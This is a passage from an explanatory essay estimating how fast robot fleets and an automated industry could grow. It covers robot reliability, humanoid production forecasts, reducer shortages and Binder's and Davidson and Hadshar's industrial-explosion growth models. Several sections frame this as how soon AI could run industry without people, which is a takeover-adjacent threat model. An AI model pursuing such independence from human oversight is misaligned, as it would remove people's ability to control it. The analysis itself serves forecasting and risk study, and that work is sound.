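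These failures don't show whether the software or the arm is at fault. To find out, researchers could have a skilled person operate the arm with the same cameras and controls. If the person can fit the puzzle piece, the arm is good enough and the software is at fault. If the person fails too, better software may not help much.

Physical Intelligence made a similar comparison in its T-shirt test. The model and experienced operators who were using the robot for the first time both succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, so the model controlled the robot about as well as they did. But the operators would probably have improved with practice, so 80 per cent is unlikely to be the limit of what the arms could do.

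Overall, the results of 2026 favour Cotra on arrival time, at least for simple handling. The same kinds of arms and grippers became much more useful when the software improved. Lee's case is stronger on work that depends on touch and on how long robots last.

### Errors in long jobs

A robot that succeeds 99 per cent of the time sounds nearly finished, but industrial jobs have many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing n steps is:

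P(finish) = pⁿ

A robot that succeeds at each step of a 100-step repair 99 per cent of the time would complete the whole repair about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 99.9 per cent success per step, it would complete the repair about 90 per cent of the time. To complete it 99 per cent of the time, the robot would need about 99.99 per cent success per step.

Goldberg's figures give a rough idea of how reliable a mature industrial machine is. Ambi's robots sorted more than 100 million parcels while recording 22 years of data, or about 520 an hour. They drop a parcel "a few times an hour". If that means three times, they succeed with about 99.4 per cent of parcels. At that rate per step, a 100-step job in which every step must succeed would be completed a little more than half the time. Sorting was a good job to automate early partly because dropping one parcel doesn't spoil the next.

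Robots can finish long jobs more reliably if they can correct their mistakes. Suppose a robot detects every failed step and can safely try once more, again with a 99 per cent chance of success. Only one step in 10,000 then fails twice, and the chance of finishing the 100-step repair rises from 37 to 99 per cent. Helix 2.5 corrected a mistake this way in Figure's demonstration, when it missed a toy and tried again from another angle. But a second attempt doesn't help if the first one cracked a wafer or damaged a high-voltage cable. Better planning and perception could therefore make up for unsteady hands in much of the work, but not where mistakes are irreversible.

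### Whether robots could maintain themselves

Lee's worry about wear leads to a second calculation. Suppose a robot works M hours on average before something breaks, and each repair takes R robot-hours. Every hour of work then creates R ÷ M hours of repairs, so:

share of the fleet's work spent on repairs = R ÷ M

A fleet can maintain itself only if R, the robot-hours needed for each repair, is less than M, the hours a robot works between failures. For example, if each robot's elbow motor fails every 100 hours and the repair takes 20 robot-hours, repairs use a fifth of the fleet's time and leave four-fifths for other work. If the repair takes 120 robot-hours, the robots can't keep up even if they do nothing else, and broken robots accumulate until no working ones are left.

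R includes far more than the time to swap the motor. Without people, robots would also have to make the new motor, mine the copper and other metals in it, and deliver it. People do most of this work today, so nobody can measure the full value of R. Modular robots with a few standard parts would reduce R, and sturdier joints would increase M.

Robots also wear out and have to be replaced. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed a life of 20,000 hours. If building a replacement took 4,000 robot-hours, from ore to finished machine, replacing robots would use another fifth of the fleet's work. In the first example, that would leave 60 per cent for power stations, chip factories and growth.

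Batteries are a smaller problem. If robots had to charge for as long as they ran, AI would need twice as many of them, which is only one extra doubling in the build-out. Machines bolted to a factory floor can use mains power instead.

Some evidence suggests that companies can use experience to make robots wear out more slowly. Figure found weaknesses in its robot's forearm and wrist electronics during a pilot at a BMW factory and redesigned them for its next robot, according to Sacra's *Figure AI*. Another robot maker, Almond, has taken a small step towards robots that build robots. Its robot smooths the edges of spacers used in its own assembly. Almond achieved this after four days of work with Physical Intelligence's models, according to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026).

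### Robots at work in late 2026

About five million industrial robots were operating in 2025, but few of them were humanoids or used the latest AI models. The BMW pilot, in South Carolina, is one of the better documented humanoid deployments. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding in about 1,250 hours over ten months. That is about one part every 50 seconds, for about six hours each working day.

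The robot did one job in an area BMW had prepared for it with safety barriers, partitions and better wireless coverage. The published figures don't include how often people had to intervene. Figure has since put 40 of its newer robots in the same factory, according to Sacra.

Other deployments are also narrow. By June 2026, Robot.com had placed nearly 40 wheeled humanoids with about a dozen customers, according to 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026). One at a golf course loads food into delivery robots and helps staff pack orders. In Utah, a wheel loader with no operator inside uses Physical Intelligence's software to scoop material into a dump truck on a commercial site. Some of Physical Intelligence's partners had trouble with network connections because most of their robots depended on models running in distant data centres. The company still had no revenue in October,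 according to Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026).

People remain involved in most of this work. Operators help Ambi's machines when they drop parcels. Buyers of the $20,000 NEO home robot can book a remote expert for chores it can't manage alone. A warehouse using Physical Intelligence's models packed 165 items an hour, but the company's partner there says it still has a "remote intervention team".

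The clearest measure of robots' dependence on people comes from a laundry business, where a robot with Physical Intelligence's software worked autonomously 92 per cent of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). If a fleet of 100 million robots needed a person for the other 8 per cent, 8 million people would have to be operating them at any moment, or 24 million in total to cover three shifts. At 99.9 per cent autonomy, the fleet would need 100,000 operators at a time, plus people to repair the robots.

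## How fast robots can be manufactured

Better software could reach every humanoid robot within days, but few of these robots exist. Companies installed about 16,000 in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. They shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), which cites Counterpoint. Together that is about 54,000 robots. A fleet of 100 million would be nearly 2,000 times as large, which would take about 11 doublings. Those would take five and a half years if the fleet doubled every six months, and almost 15 if it doubled every 16 months.

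In an April 2026 report for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière tried to estimate how fast robots could realistically be produced. They suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so that demand is nearly unlimited and money is no obstacle. They use two methods. The first is to study past cases of sudden jumps in demand for a product, as in war. The second is to estimate what factories and parts the robots would require.

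### How many robots factories make now

Epoch AI starts from estimates of output in 2025 and of how quickly it had been doubling since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

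The six-month figure for humanoids is a weak basis for a forecast. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most humanoids sold today are for research and publicity, and that demand may run out long before production reaches that scale. But manufacturers haven't yet invested much in automated production lines, because demand hasn't required it, so growth could continue if the robots become more useful.

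The trend for quadrupeds is more reliable, because customers already use them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese manufacturers have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90 per cent, and the cheapest models cost about $1,600.

The forecast for humanoids depends heavily on which doubling time continues:

output in 2030 = 16,000 × 2^(60 ÷ doubling time in months)

If production of humanoid robots doubled every six months, it would reach about 16 million a year by 2030. If it doubled every nine months, it would reach 1.6 million, and if it doubled every 16 months, about 0.2 million. Epoch AI assumes that growth will have slowed to the nine-month pace by the end of 2027.

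Market researchers' forecasts fall between the two lower figures. In April 2026, IDC (2026) forecast that annual shipments would pass 510,000 by 2030. By October it had raised the forecast to 750,000 (Gasgoo's *IDC*, 2026), which implies that shipments will double about every 11 months. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 a year in China alone, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). These forecasts estimate what customers will buy, so they are a poor guide to how many robots factories could make if robots suddenly became far more useful.

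### Robots delivered in 2026

Counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, and IDC nearly 25,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites another firm's count of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's count of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that a second Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000.

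Definitions probably explain some of the disagreement. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that the International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 humanoids for 2025, but that count included only robots taller than 140 centimetres and meant for commercial work beyond research and entertainment. Even a twofold error in the starting number would shift a forecast by only one doubling time.

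Growth in robot shipments seems to be slowing slightly, based on figures from Counterpoint Research. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier, which means they doubled about every six months. For the whole year, Counterpoint projects more than 50,000, a doubling about every seven months. To keep doubling shipments every six months, companies would have to ship 64,000 robots in 2026, including about 26,000 in the last quarter, after some 16,000 in the third.

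Most of these robots still don't do industrial work. More than 60 per cent of the first half's shipments went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Manufacturing and warehouses received 13 and 5 per cent, about 4,000 robots between them. Gasgoo describes more than 300 of the Chinese company AgiBot's robots performing and leading tours at a theme park, and 100 working as shopping guides in ASDA stores. AgiBot's robots also test tablet computers on a production line in Nanchang, which is closer to the work an independent AI would need.

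AgiBot, one of the largest manufacturers, said it had built 20,000 humanoids by September (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). Its rival Unitree reported about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by August (Gasgoo, *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*, 2026). Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia (Fortune, 2026).

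Announced targets are often much higher than deliveries. UBTECH, another Chinese company, raised its 2026 target for one line of humanoids from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000, but it delivered only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year. The American company Agility has a stated target of 10,000 humanoids a year for its RoboFab factory, but Epoch AI estimates that it makes between 150 and 500.

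Ordinary industrial robots are far more numerous, but their number grows slowly. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, companies installed more than 600,000 in 2025, up 11 per cent, including 354,000 in China. The five million in use are more than double the number seven years earlier. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that pace, annual installations would take about ten years to double. The forecast assumes no sudden leap in what robots can do, whereas Epoch AI's two methods address the case where such a leap occurs.

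### What factories did in past demand shocks

Epoch AI compares the growth rate of annual output before and after each shock. The last column of the table gives the doubling time at the later rate.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
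| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

The war raised the yearly growth multiple for American fighters from 1.25 to 2.8, a factor of about 2.2. The factor was 1.7 for American tanks and 1.4 for Soviet ones. Epoch AI uses 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases. Rubber was well above that range and drones were below it.

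Quadruped output has been growing about 2.3-fold a year. A shock of this size would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5-fold, and Epoch AI estimates that output would then double every five to eight months. It expects output of arms, wheeled robots and drones to double every 10 to 16 months. Arm output now takes about eight years to double.

Epoch AI imagines that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoid robots a year. Three years of wartime growth would then raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year.

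American tank production is a precedent for speeding up robot production, because it was already growing quickly and still sped up. But governments could order car factories to make tanks, whereas a car factory's owner might prefer to keep making cars rather than switch to robots. Even with huge government funding, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Drone production for the war in Ukraine started in small workshops and grew to more than two million a year, but drones are much simpler to build than humanoid robots.

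Robots that could do most manual jobs would be worth more than anything in the table, so investors might spend more than wartime governments did. Production could then grow faster than in the historical cases, if money can buy factories and parts quickly enough.

### Building the factories

Tesla's Shanghai factory went from breaking ground to building trial cars in eight months. Epoch AI considers this one of the better comparisons for a robot factory, because assembling a car is mechanically similar to assembling a humanoid. It estimates that building a robot factory in China would take six to nine months with unlimited money, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more.

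Converting an existing car factory is a quicker option in the West. Ford converted a three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. This makes the factory conversions in the *AI 2027* scenario more credible. In that scenario, however, they lead to production of a million robots of all kinds a month by mid-2028, far more than Epoch AI considers plausible for humanoids by then.

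Epoch AI bases its estimate of the space needed to make robots on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot robot factory. It assumes that RoboFab can make 6,000 robots a year, 60 per cent of its target. That is about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to a car factory's 0.1 vehicles. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, or some 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

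This estimate depends on output that RoboFab hasn't achieved. At 500 robots a year, it makes about a twelfth as many robots per square foot as the estimate assumes, and making ten million humanoids a year at that density would take 1.4 billion square feet of factory space. The car industry's output per square foot is a good reason to expect improvement, but a new manufacturer might take years to match it.

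Labour looks like a smaller problem. Epoch AI estimates that the 20 factories would take about 40,000 workers to build and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run. The upper figure is not much more than TSMC's workforce. Most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, so companies could train people while building the factories. Suppliers would need many more workers to make the parts.

### The shortage of reducers

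Factories already make most robot parts in such large numbers that humanoids would barely add to demand. For example, they make about seven billion cameras a year. The part most likely to run short is the reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer slows the rotation and increases the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers.

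Epoch AI divides the world's yearly output of each part by the number in one robot:

most robots possible per year = parts made per year ÷ parts per robot

Robots use planetary reducers in load-bearing joints such as the thighs. Suppliers make about three million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids with six each. They also make two million cycloidal reducers a year, which are common in elbows. Each humanoid needs four, so that is also enough for 500,000. Production of strain wave gears, which are more compact and used in wrists and fingers, would be enough for about a million humanoids a year.

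The world makes enough reducers for about half a million humanoids a year, about 30 times the output of 2025, so reducers don't limit production yet. The true limit is lower because this estimate assumes that humanoids get every reducer, and other machines, such as quadrupeds, need planetary reducers too. If companies solved the reducer shortage, other parts would soon run short. Current output of torque sensors and precise position sensors would support about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and that of servo motors about 4.5 million, although Epoch AI thinks these figures are probably too low.

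Better hands would make the shortage worse. Epoch AI based its calculation on a fairly cheap robot without very dexterous hands. Each hand of Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, the powered units that move its joints. If most companies chose designs like that, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers, and many would have to be much smaller than the ones suppliers make now. So if Lee is right that robots need far better hands, the build-out would probably also take longer.

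Reducers are still much easier to make than chips, because their parts must be accurate to micrometres instead of nanometres and the factories don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly and accept lower profits than the Japanese companies that led the market. Epoch AI considers a fourfold increase in production by 2030 a reasonable minimum, and thinks a demand shock could raise production 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

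### Output by the end of 2030

If a demand shock came at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and expanding the supply of parts. That would leave about two years of rapid growth in humanoid production before the end of 2030. Epoch AI therefore gives lower figures for humanoids than the wartime comparisons alone suggest.

| Yearly output at the end of 2030 | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very difficult |
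|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Drone production can grow faster in the first year because it doesn't need purpose-built factories. The main shortage would be of propellers, which are much easier to make than reducers, and possibly of chips.

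So there could be millions of humanoids within three years of a breakthrough in robot skill, but 100 million would take longer. If yearly output grew at a steady rate from 200,000 to 10 million over those three years, only about 8 million humanoids would exist at the end of 2030.

### Comparison with Lee's 10 to 20 years

Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years covers the time from a working prototype to a fleet of 100 million or a billion robots. Epoch AI's estimates stop after three years. To allow a comparison, the table shows how many years after the shock each fleet would be complete if output kept doubling every year or every two years and no robots wore out.

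| Yearly output at the end of 2030 | Later doubling time | Years to 100 million | Years to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 year | 6 | 9 |
| 10 million | 2 years | 7 | 13 |
| 2 million | 1 year | 8 | 11 |
| 2 million | 2 years | 11 | 18 |

Lee's range fits Epoch AI's evidence well for a billion robots but looks somewhat pessimistic for 100 million, since three of the four cases take less than ten years. However, Lee counts from the prototype, while Epoch AI assumes that factories are already making 200,000 humanoids a year when capable robots arrive. If the first capable robot had a new kind of body, companies would have to make it reliable and affordable before they could expand production, and the suppliers of its parts might not exist.

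Cost probably wouldn't add much to the delay once production was growing. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* puts the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000 when factories make 10,000 a year. If each doubling of production reduced the cost by 20 per cent, as happened with solar panels, ten doublings would bring it to about $10,000. In other industries, the reduction per doubling has ranged from 5 to 40 per cent. At 5 per cent, the robot would still cost about $60,000 after ten doublings, which, though expensive for a household, is cheap for a machine that replaces several shifts of factory workers.

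Wear would limit how large a robot fleet could grow. A robot with the 20,000-hour life that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed would last only about 2.3 years if it worked around the clock. A fleet of 100 million would then need about 44 million new robots a year to stay the same size. If factories made only 10 million a year, the fleet would stop growing at about 23 million. If robots lasted ten years, the same output would sustain a fleet of 100 million, so durability could matter as much as the number of factories.

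Politics could also slow the expansion, especially outside China. IDC attributes about 78 per cent of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 to China, and the Chinese industry report that Tao and Zhang describe gives 97 per cent. An American company that couldn't buy Chinese robots or reducers would need new suppliers, and would have to convert car plants or wait two years for new factories.

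Epoch AI omits two factors that would make production faster. It assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. A superhuman AI might design simpler robots, find substitutes for scarce parts and plan many factories at once, though it would still have to wait for builders and machine tools. Epoch AI also mostly leaves out the work robots could do building factories and making parts for more robots. It expects this work to shorten its timelines after the first few waves of production, once enough capable robots are working.

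## How fast an automated industry could copy itself

Epoch AI's figures mostly describe people building robots. If robots could do that work, they would build factories that make more robots, which would build more factories. Growth would not have to wait for more workers to grow up and learn the job. This loop could make physical production grow very fast, which is called an industrial explosion. The speed of the explosion largely determines the build-out time.

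Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, tries to estimate how fast an automated industry could copy itself. They expect a whole system of factories and machines to do the copying, rather than any single robot. Many factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the system could reproduce everything in it.

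### Three stages

In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI watches through cameras, tells them how to do it better and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They get a factor of two from making ordinary workers as productive as very good ones, a factor of three from running every firm as well as the top firms, and another factor of two from office workers who take up manual work after AI replaces them. Multiplied together, these give 12, which they round to ten.

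A tenfold increase in output looks high. American factories at the 90th percentile get only about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than average ones, and poor management and other causes that AI could remove explain about a third of the spread. Better instructions also can't supply the extra steel and machines the increase would need. But this stage requires no new robots, so it could begin as soon as AI is clever enough. It resembles the society Lee imagines, in which an AI makes the decisions and people with earpieces carry them out.

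In the second stage, robots and other machines gradually take over the physical work. In the third, very small machines do the building, because small things generally copy themselves faster than large ones. Cotra considers these machines a possible shortcut to self-sufficiency.

### Two estimates of the first doubling

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the number of robots would initially take to double. They assume today's machinery and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

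One way to estimate how fast an automated industry could copy itself is to compare the value of what factories make with the value of their buildings and machines. In 2022, American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The source gives both figures in billions, evidently a slip for trillions, but the ratio is the same.) If all that output consisted of new buildings and machines, matching the existing stock would take 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about two years. If very capable AI made the factories two to four times as productive, as the estimate assumes, the time would fall to a year or less.

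The other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. However, that price assumes the factory already exists, and a new one usually takes a year or two to build. Allowing for this raises the estimate to one to two years. If half the robot's price is the pay of engineers and managers whom AI could replace, the estimate falls to about a year or less.

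Both estimates therefore reach one year only by making generous assumptions about how much AI would contribute. Davidson and Hadshar's one-year figure is also less firm than it looks, because they conclude in their appendix that the first doublings would probably take "a few years".

They expect growth to speed up as companies learn to make robots more cheaply. Judging by other industries, they think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite within six years, so physical limits would have to stop the acceleration before then.

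Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate an upper bound on the speed. Fruit flies can double in number within days, and rats in about six weeks. Some bacteria need only hours, but they may be too simple to build a modern economy. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. The comparison shows that fast copying is possible in nature, but a rat grows from food that other organisms have already made, while an automated industry would have to smelt steel and etch chips.

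Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* reaches a similar limit by calculating how fast a power system could produce the energy needed to build another one. Very light solar panels, designed to last one year instead of 25, might let the system double every ten days to a month, even after counting factories and transport. But the design relies on solar cells that nobody makes at scale yet, and Binder thinks robots and chips might take longer to copy than power stations. Doubling within weeks is a limit for mature technology, so it is a poor guide to growth in the first few years.

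### The fastest steady growth rate

Binder, a physicist by training who works at the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has made a much more detailed estimate of how fast an automated industry could copy itself early on. He uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

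From these tables Binder calculates the von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. It is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The idea is easiest to see with a single industry that makes one all-purpose product. For each unit of yearly output, the industry uses up *a* units as materials and energy, and needs *d* units to replace equipment that wears out. The rest can become new equipment. If each unit of yearly output requires *b* units of equipment, growing at a rate *g* requires *g* × *b* units of new equipment a year:

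1 − a − d = g × b

For example, if a = 0.5, d = 0.1 and b = 0.8, then g = 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 a year.

A real economy makes many products, so each of these numbers becomes a table, but the accounting is the same. Output must cover inputs, wear and new capital:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

which rearranges to:

(I − A − D)x = gBx

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The yearly output of every industry, as a list |
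| A | How much of each product an industry uses up per unit of its output |
| D | How much of each product it needs to replace wear, per unit of its output |
| B | How much of each product its buildings and machines contain, per unit of its yearly output |
| I | The identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged |
| g | The growth rate, the same for every industry |

A computer then finds the largest *g* for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation. The mix matters because an economy with too little steel can't use all its machine-builders. The fastest-growing economy makes mostly machinery, metals, energy and buildings, and very few consumer goods. At a steady rate *g*, output doubles every ln 2 ÷ *g* (about 0.69 ÷ *g*) years.

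| Binder's assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Machines work as much as they do today | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Machines work roughly round the clock, as in an emergency | 0.79 | 11 months |
| The same, with building delays and costlier mining | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Longer hours make a large difference because much equipment stands idle most of the time. American construction crews, for example, work about 40 of the week's 168 hours.

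All these figures include the cost of replacing workers with robots and computers. Binder assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and does the work of someone paid $30 an hour. If it worked day and night, it would pay for itself in six weeks. In his detailed calculation, with machines working as much as they do today, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to just over two years. Binder nevertheless writes that such an increase would not slow growth significantly. Growth would still be extremely fast, but the one-year figure depends on the assumed price of the robots.

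The calculation assumes full automation but no other new technology, and it keeps American production methods as they were in 2017. It therefore probably underestimates how fast industry could copy itself. Manufacturers have spent decades replacing workers with machinery, so they now need more equipment for each unit of output, and the fastest rate at which American industry could copy itself has more than halved since 1947. With cheap robot labour, some of the older methods would become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers might suit a robot economy better than a modern one with five workers and far more machinery. Binder's central estimate, which allows for older methods, cheaper equipment and the removal of offices, is a doubling time of four to eight months.

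The agreement between Binder's figures and those of Davidson and Hadshar is weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with the idea behind their first method, and both calculations depend on official statistics about American capital. But input-output tables for other rich countries give similar growth rates, so the result isn't unique to the United States.

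### Getting there from today's economy

An economy that makes mostly haircuts, houses and consumer goods can't start growing at the von Neumann rate immediately. To see how long the change might take, Binder imagines a small automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a fixed share of the ordinary economy's output. Its capital, *K*, therefore grows by *gK* + *sY* each year, where *Y* is the yearly output of the ordinary economy and *s* is the share invested. Starting from nothing, after *t* years it has:

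K = (sY ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector makes as much as the ordinary economy. If *k* units of capital are needed for one unit of yearly output, that happens when K = kY, so:

t = ln(1 + gk ÷ s) ÷ g

The United States spends about 13 per cent of its output on new private buildings and equipment. If the same share goes into the automated sector (*s* = 0.13), with *k* = 3 and *g* = 0.6, output doubles in about 4.5 years. If investors put in only 0.1 per cent, doubling takes about 12.5 years. The starting investment has relatively little effect because the sector soon supplies most of its own capital. Halving *g* to 0.3, with *s* back at 0.13, gives a doubling time of about 6.9 years.

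AI could become self-sufficient without matching the whole economy in size. By the same formula, an automated sector would reach a tenth of the ordinary economy's size in about a year and a half. It would probably take longer, because the formula assumes that every new factory starts work immediately and that the automated sector can make everything it needs from the first day.

Binder therefore also models 71 American industries separately, without letting people's consumption fall below today's level. Output of machinery and metals can double within months, because the economy makes little of them compared with what fast growth needs. Energy output grows much more slowly, because power stations need a lot of equipment and the economy already uses most of what they produce. With realistic building delays, it doubles in roughly four to five years. In a typical case, with half of all output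 invested and an average delay of six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes 2.3.

The number of robots passes 20 million around year four and reaches hundreds of millions by year eight, not counting building delays. These figures are roughly consistent with Epoch AI's estimates of what factories could make before robots do much of the work. The figures suggest a fleet of 100 million within about eight years, somewhat faster than Lee's 10 to 20 years.

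However, Lee starts counting from a working prototype, whereas Binder starts when machines can already do every job in the economy. Binder estimates only how long the build-out would take, not the date when it would happen. He says that today's systems are not close to doing everything people can do, and that nobody knows whether AI that can will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

Binder discussed the series with Moorhouse (2026) in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview, commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. This is fair, because the tables can only show how fast industry could grow if someone achieved full automation.

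### What people still do in automated factories

A "dark" factory can run with the lights off because nobody works on the production floor. Such a factory can still be far from independent of people, who may supply and repair its machines. Cotra notes that even in almost fully automated factories, somebody picks things up and puts them down.

TSMC's chip factories use automatic carriers, but the company still employs tens of thousands of people. Lee suspects that machines already do most of the routine work there, and that people remain because machines sometimes need fixing and somebody has to work the night shift. If so, counting the tasks that machines do would make these factories look closer to running without people than they are. The remaining jobs are rare, varied and hard to practise, and Binder's calculation starts from the point when robots can do all of them.

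### Know-how

Much of the knowledge needed for those jobs is tacit. Lee gives the example of an expert in Taiwan who knows that a particular machine needs certain settings to avoid a certain problem. He suspects that the difficulty of passing on such knowledge limits the building of chip factories in America more than a shortage of workers does.

Cotra expects AI to learn much of this know-how on the job, but she also thinks it could become good enough at learning that it wouldn't need such training. It would read the textbooks for an unfamiliar task, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee wonders how much of the necessary information AI would have.

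Tacit knowledge is a much bigger obstacle to the first automated chip factory than to the hundredth. A human expert has to train each successor, which can take years, but once an AI has learned the job, a company can copy it to every factory it builds. New machines would still have quirks, but the AI would already know how experts had dealt with similar ones. So if Lee is right, the need for tacit knowledge mainly lengthens the arrival time. It would also lengthen the build-out if AI had to rediscover that knowledge after the experts had died, because each failed experiment in a chip factory can take months.

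### Chips and the machines that make them

Robots need chips to run the AI that controls them. Binder's central assumption is that a server with eight AI chips can do as much computing as about 30 human brains. On that basis, 100 million robots working nonstop would need about 3.3 million servers, or 27 million chips. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously. If each robot needed 100 times as much computing, the robots would need 2.7 billion chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's computing power at least 100,000 times higher than Binder does, though their figure now looks much too high.

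Binder doubts that chip production would hold back the whole economy. Chip factories are a small part of all the buildings and machines that an automated economy would need, so it could afford to build many at once, even if each took a long time. A simple formula shows how much waiting costs. If an economy would grow at a rate *c* without delays, and new equipment starts work after an average of *L* years, then:

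g = c × e^(−gL)

| Average delay | Doubling time when c = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 months |
| 6 months | 14 months |
| 2 years | 22 months |
| 4 years | 31 months |

Because builders use materials gradually, the average delay is only about half the construction time. Even with very slow construction, growth would therefore be far faster than any in history.

This answers the worry that chip factories take too long to build, but a shortage of the most advanced lithography machines could still limit how many factories get built. ASML and its suppliers can make only so many of these machines, however much buyers pay. An automated industry would have to expand all those suppliers or learn to do their work.

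Input-output tables can easily hide such a problem. They add up dollars, so a machine that only one company can make and a machine that dozens can make both appear as spending on equipment. Binder acknowledges that he hasn't studied chips in detail and might miss a bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry. His transition model also assumes that American factories supply all the extra production. But the United States now depends on Taiwan for most advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that print them, so the model assumes abilities that American industry doesn't yet have.

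Lacking a single cheap part could stop growth. Suppose an automated industry could make everything except one kind of valve, and had a stock that would last ten years at its current size. If the industry doubled every year, it would use up the valves in about three years. It could then redesign the machines, find a substitute or stop growing. An industry short of the most advanced chips could make older kinds instead, which need simpler lithography machines but use more electricity for the same work.

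These problems seem more likely to delay an industrial explosion than to prevent it, since AI able to do every human job could presumably learn to make a valve. But the delay could last years for each difficult part, and nobody has a list of them. Binder's one-year doubling time is therefore more convincing for steel, machinery and buildings than for the entire supply chain that AI depends on.

### The last human tasks

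Economists have a more general version of this objection. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a chain of essential tasks and call the scarcest ones weak links. Doing some tasks extremely well can't fully make up for a shortage of others. They calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

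new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

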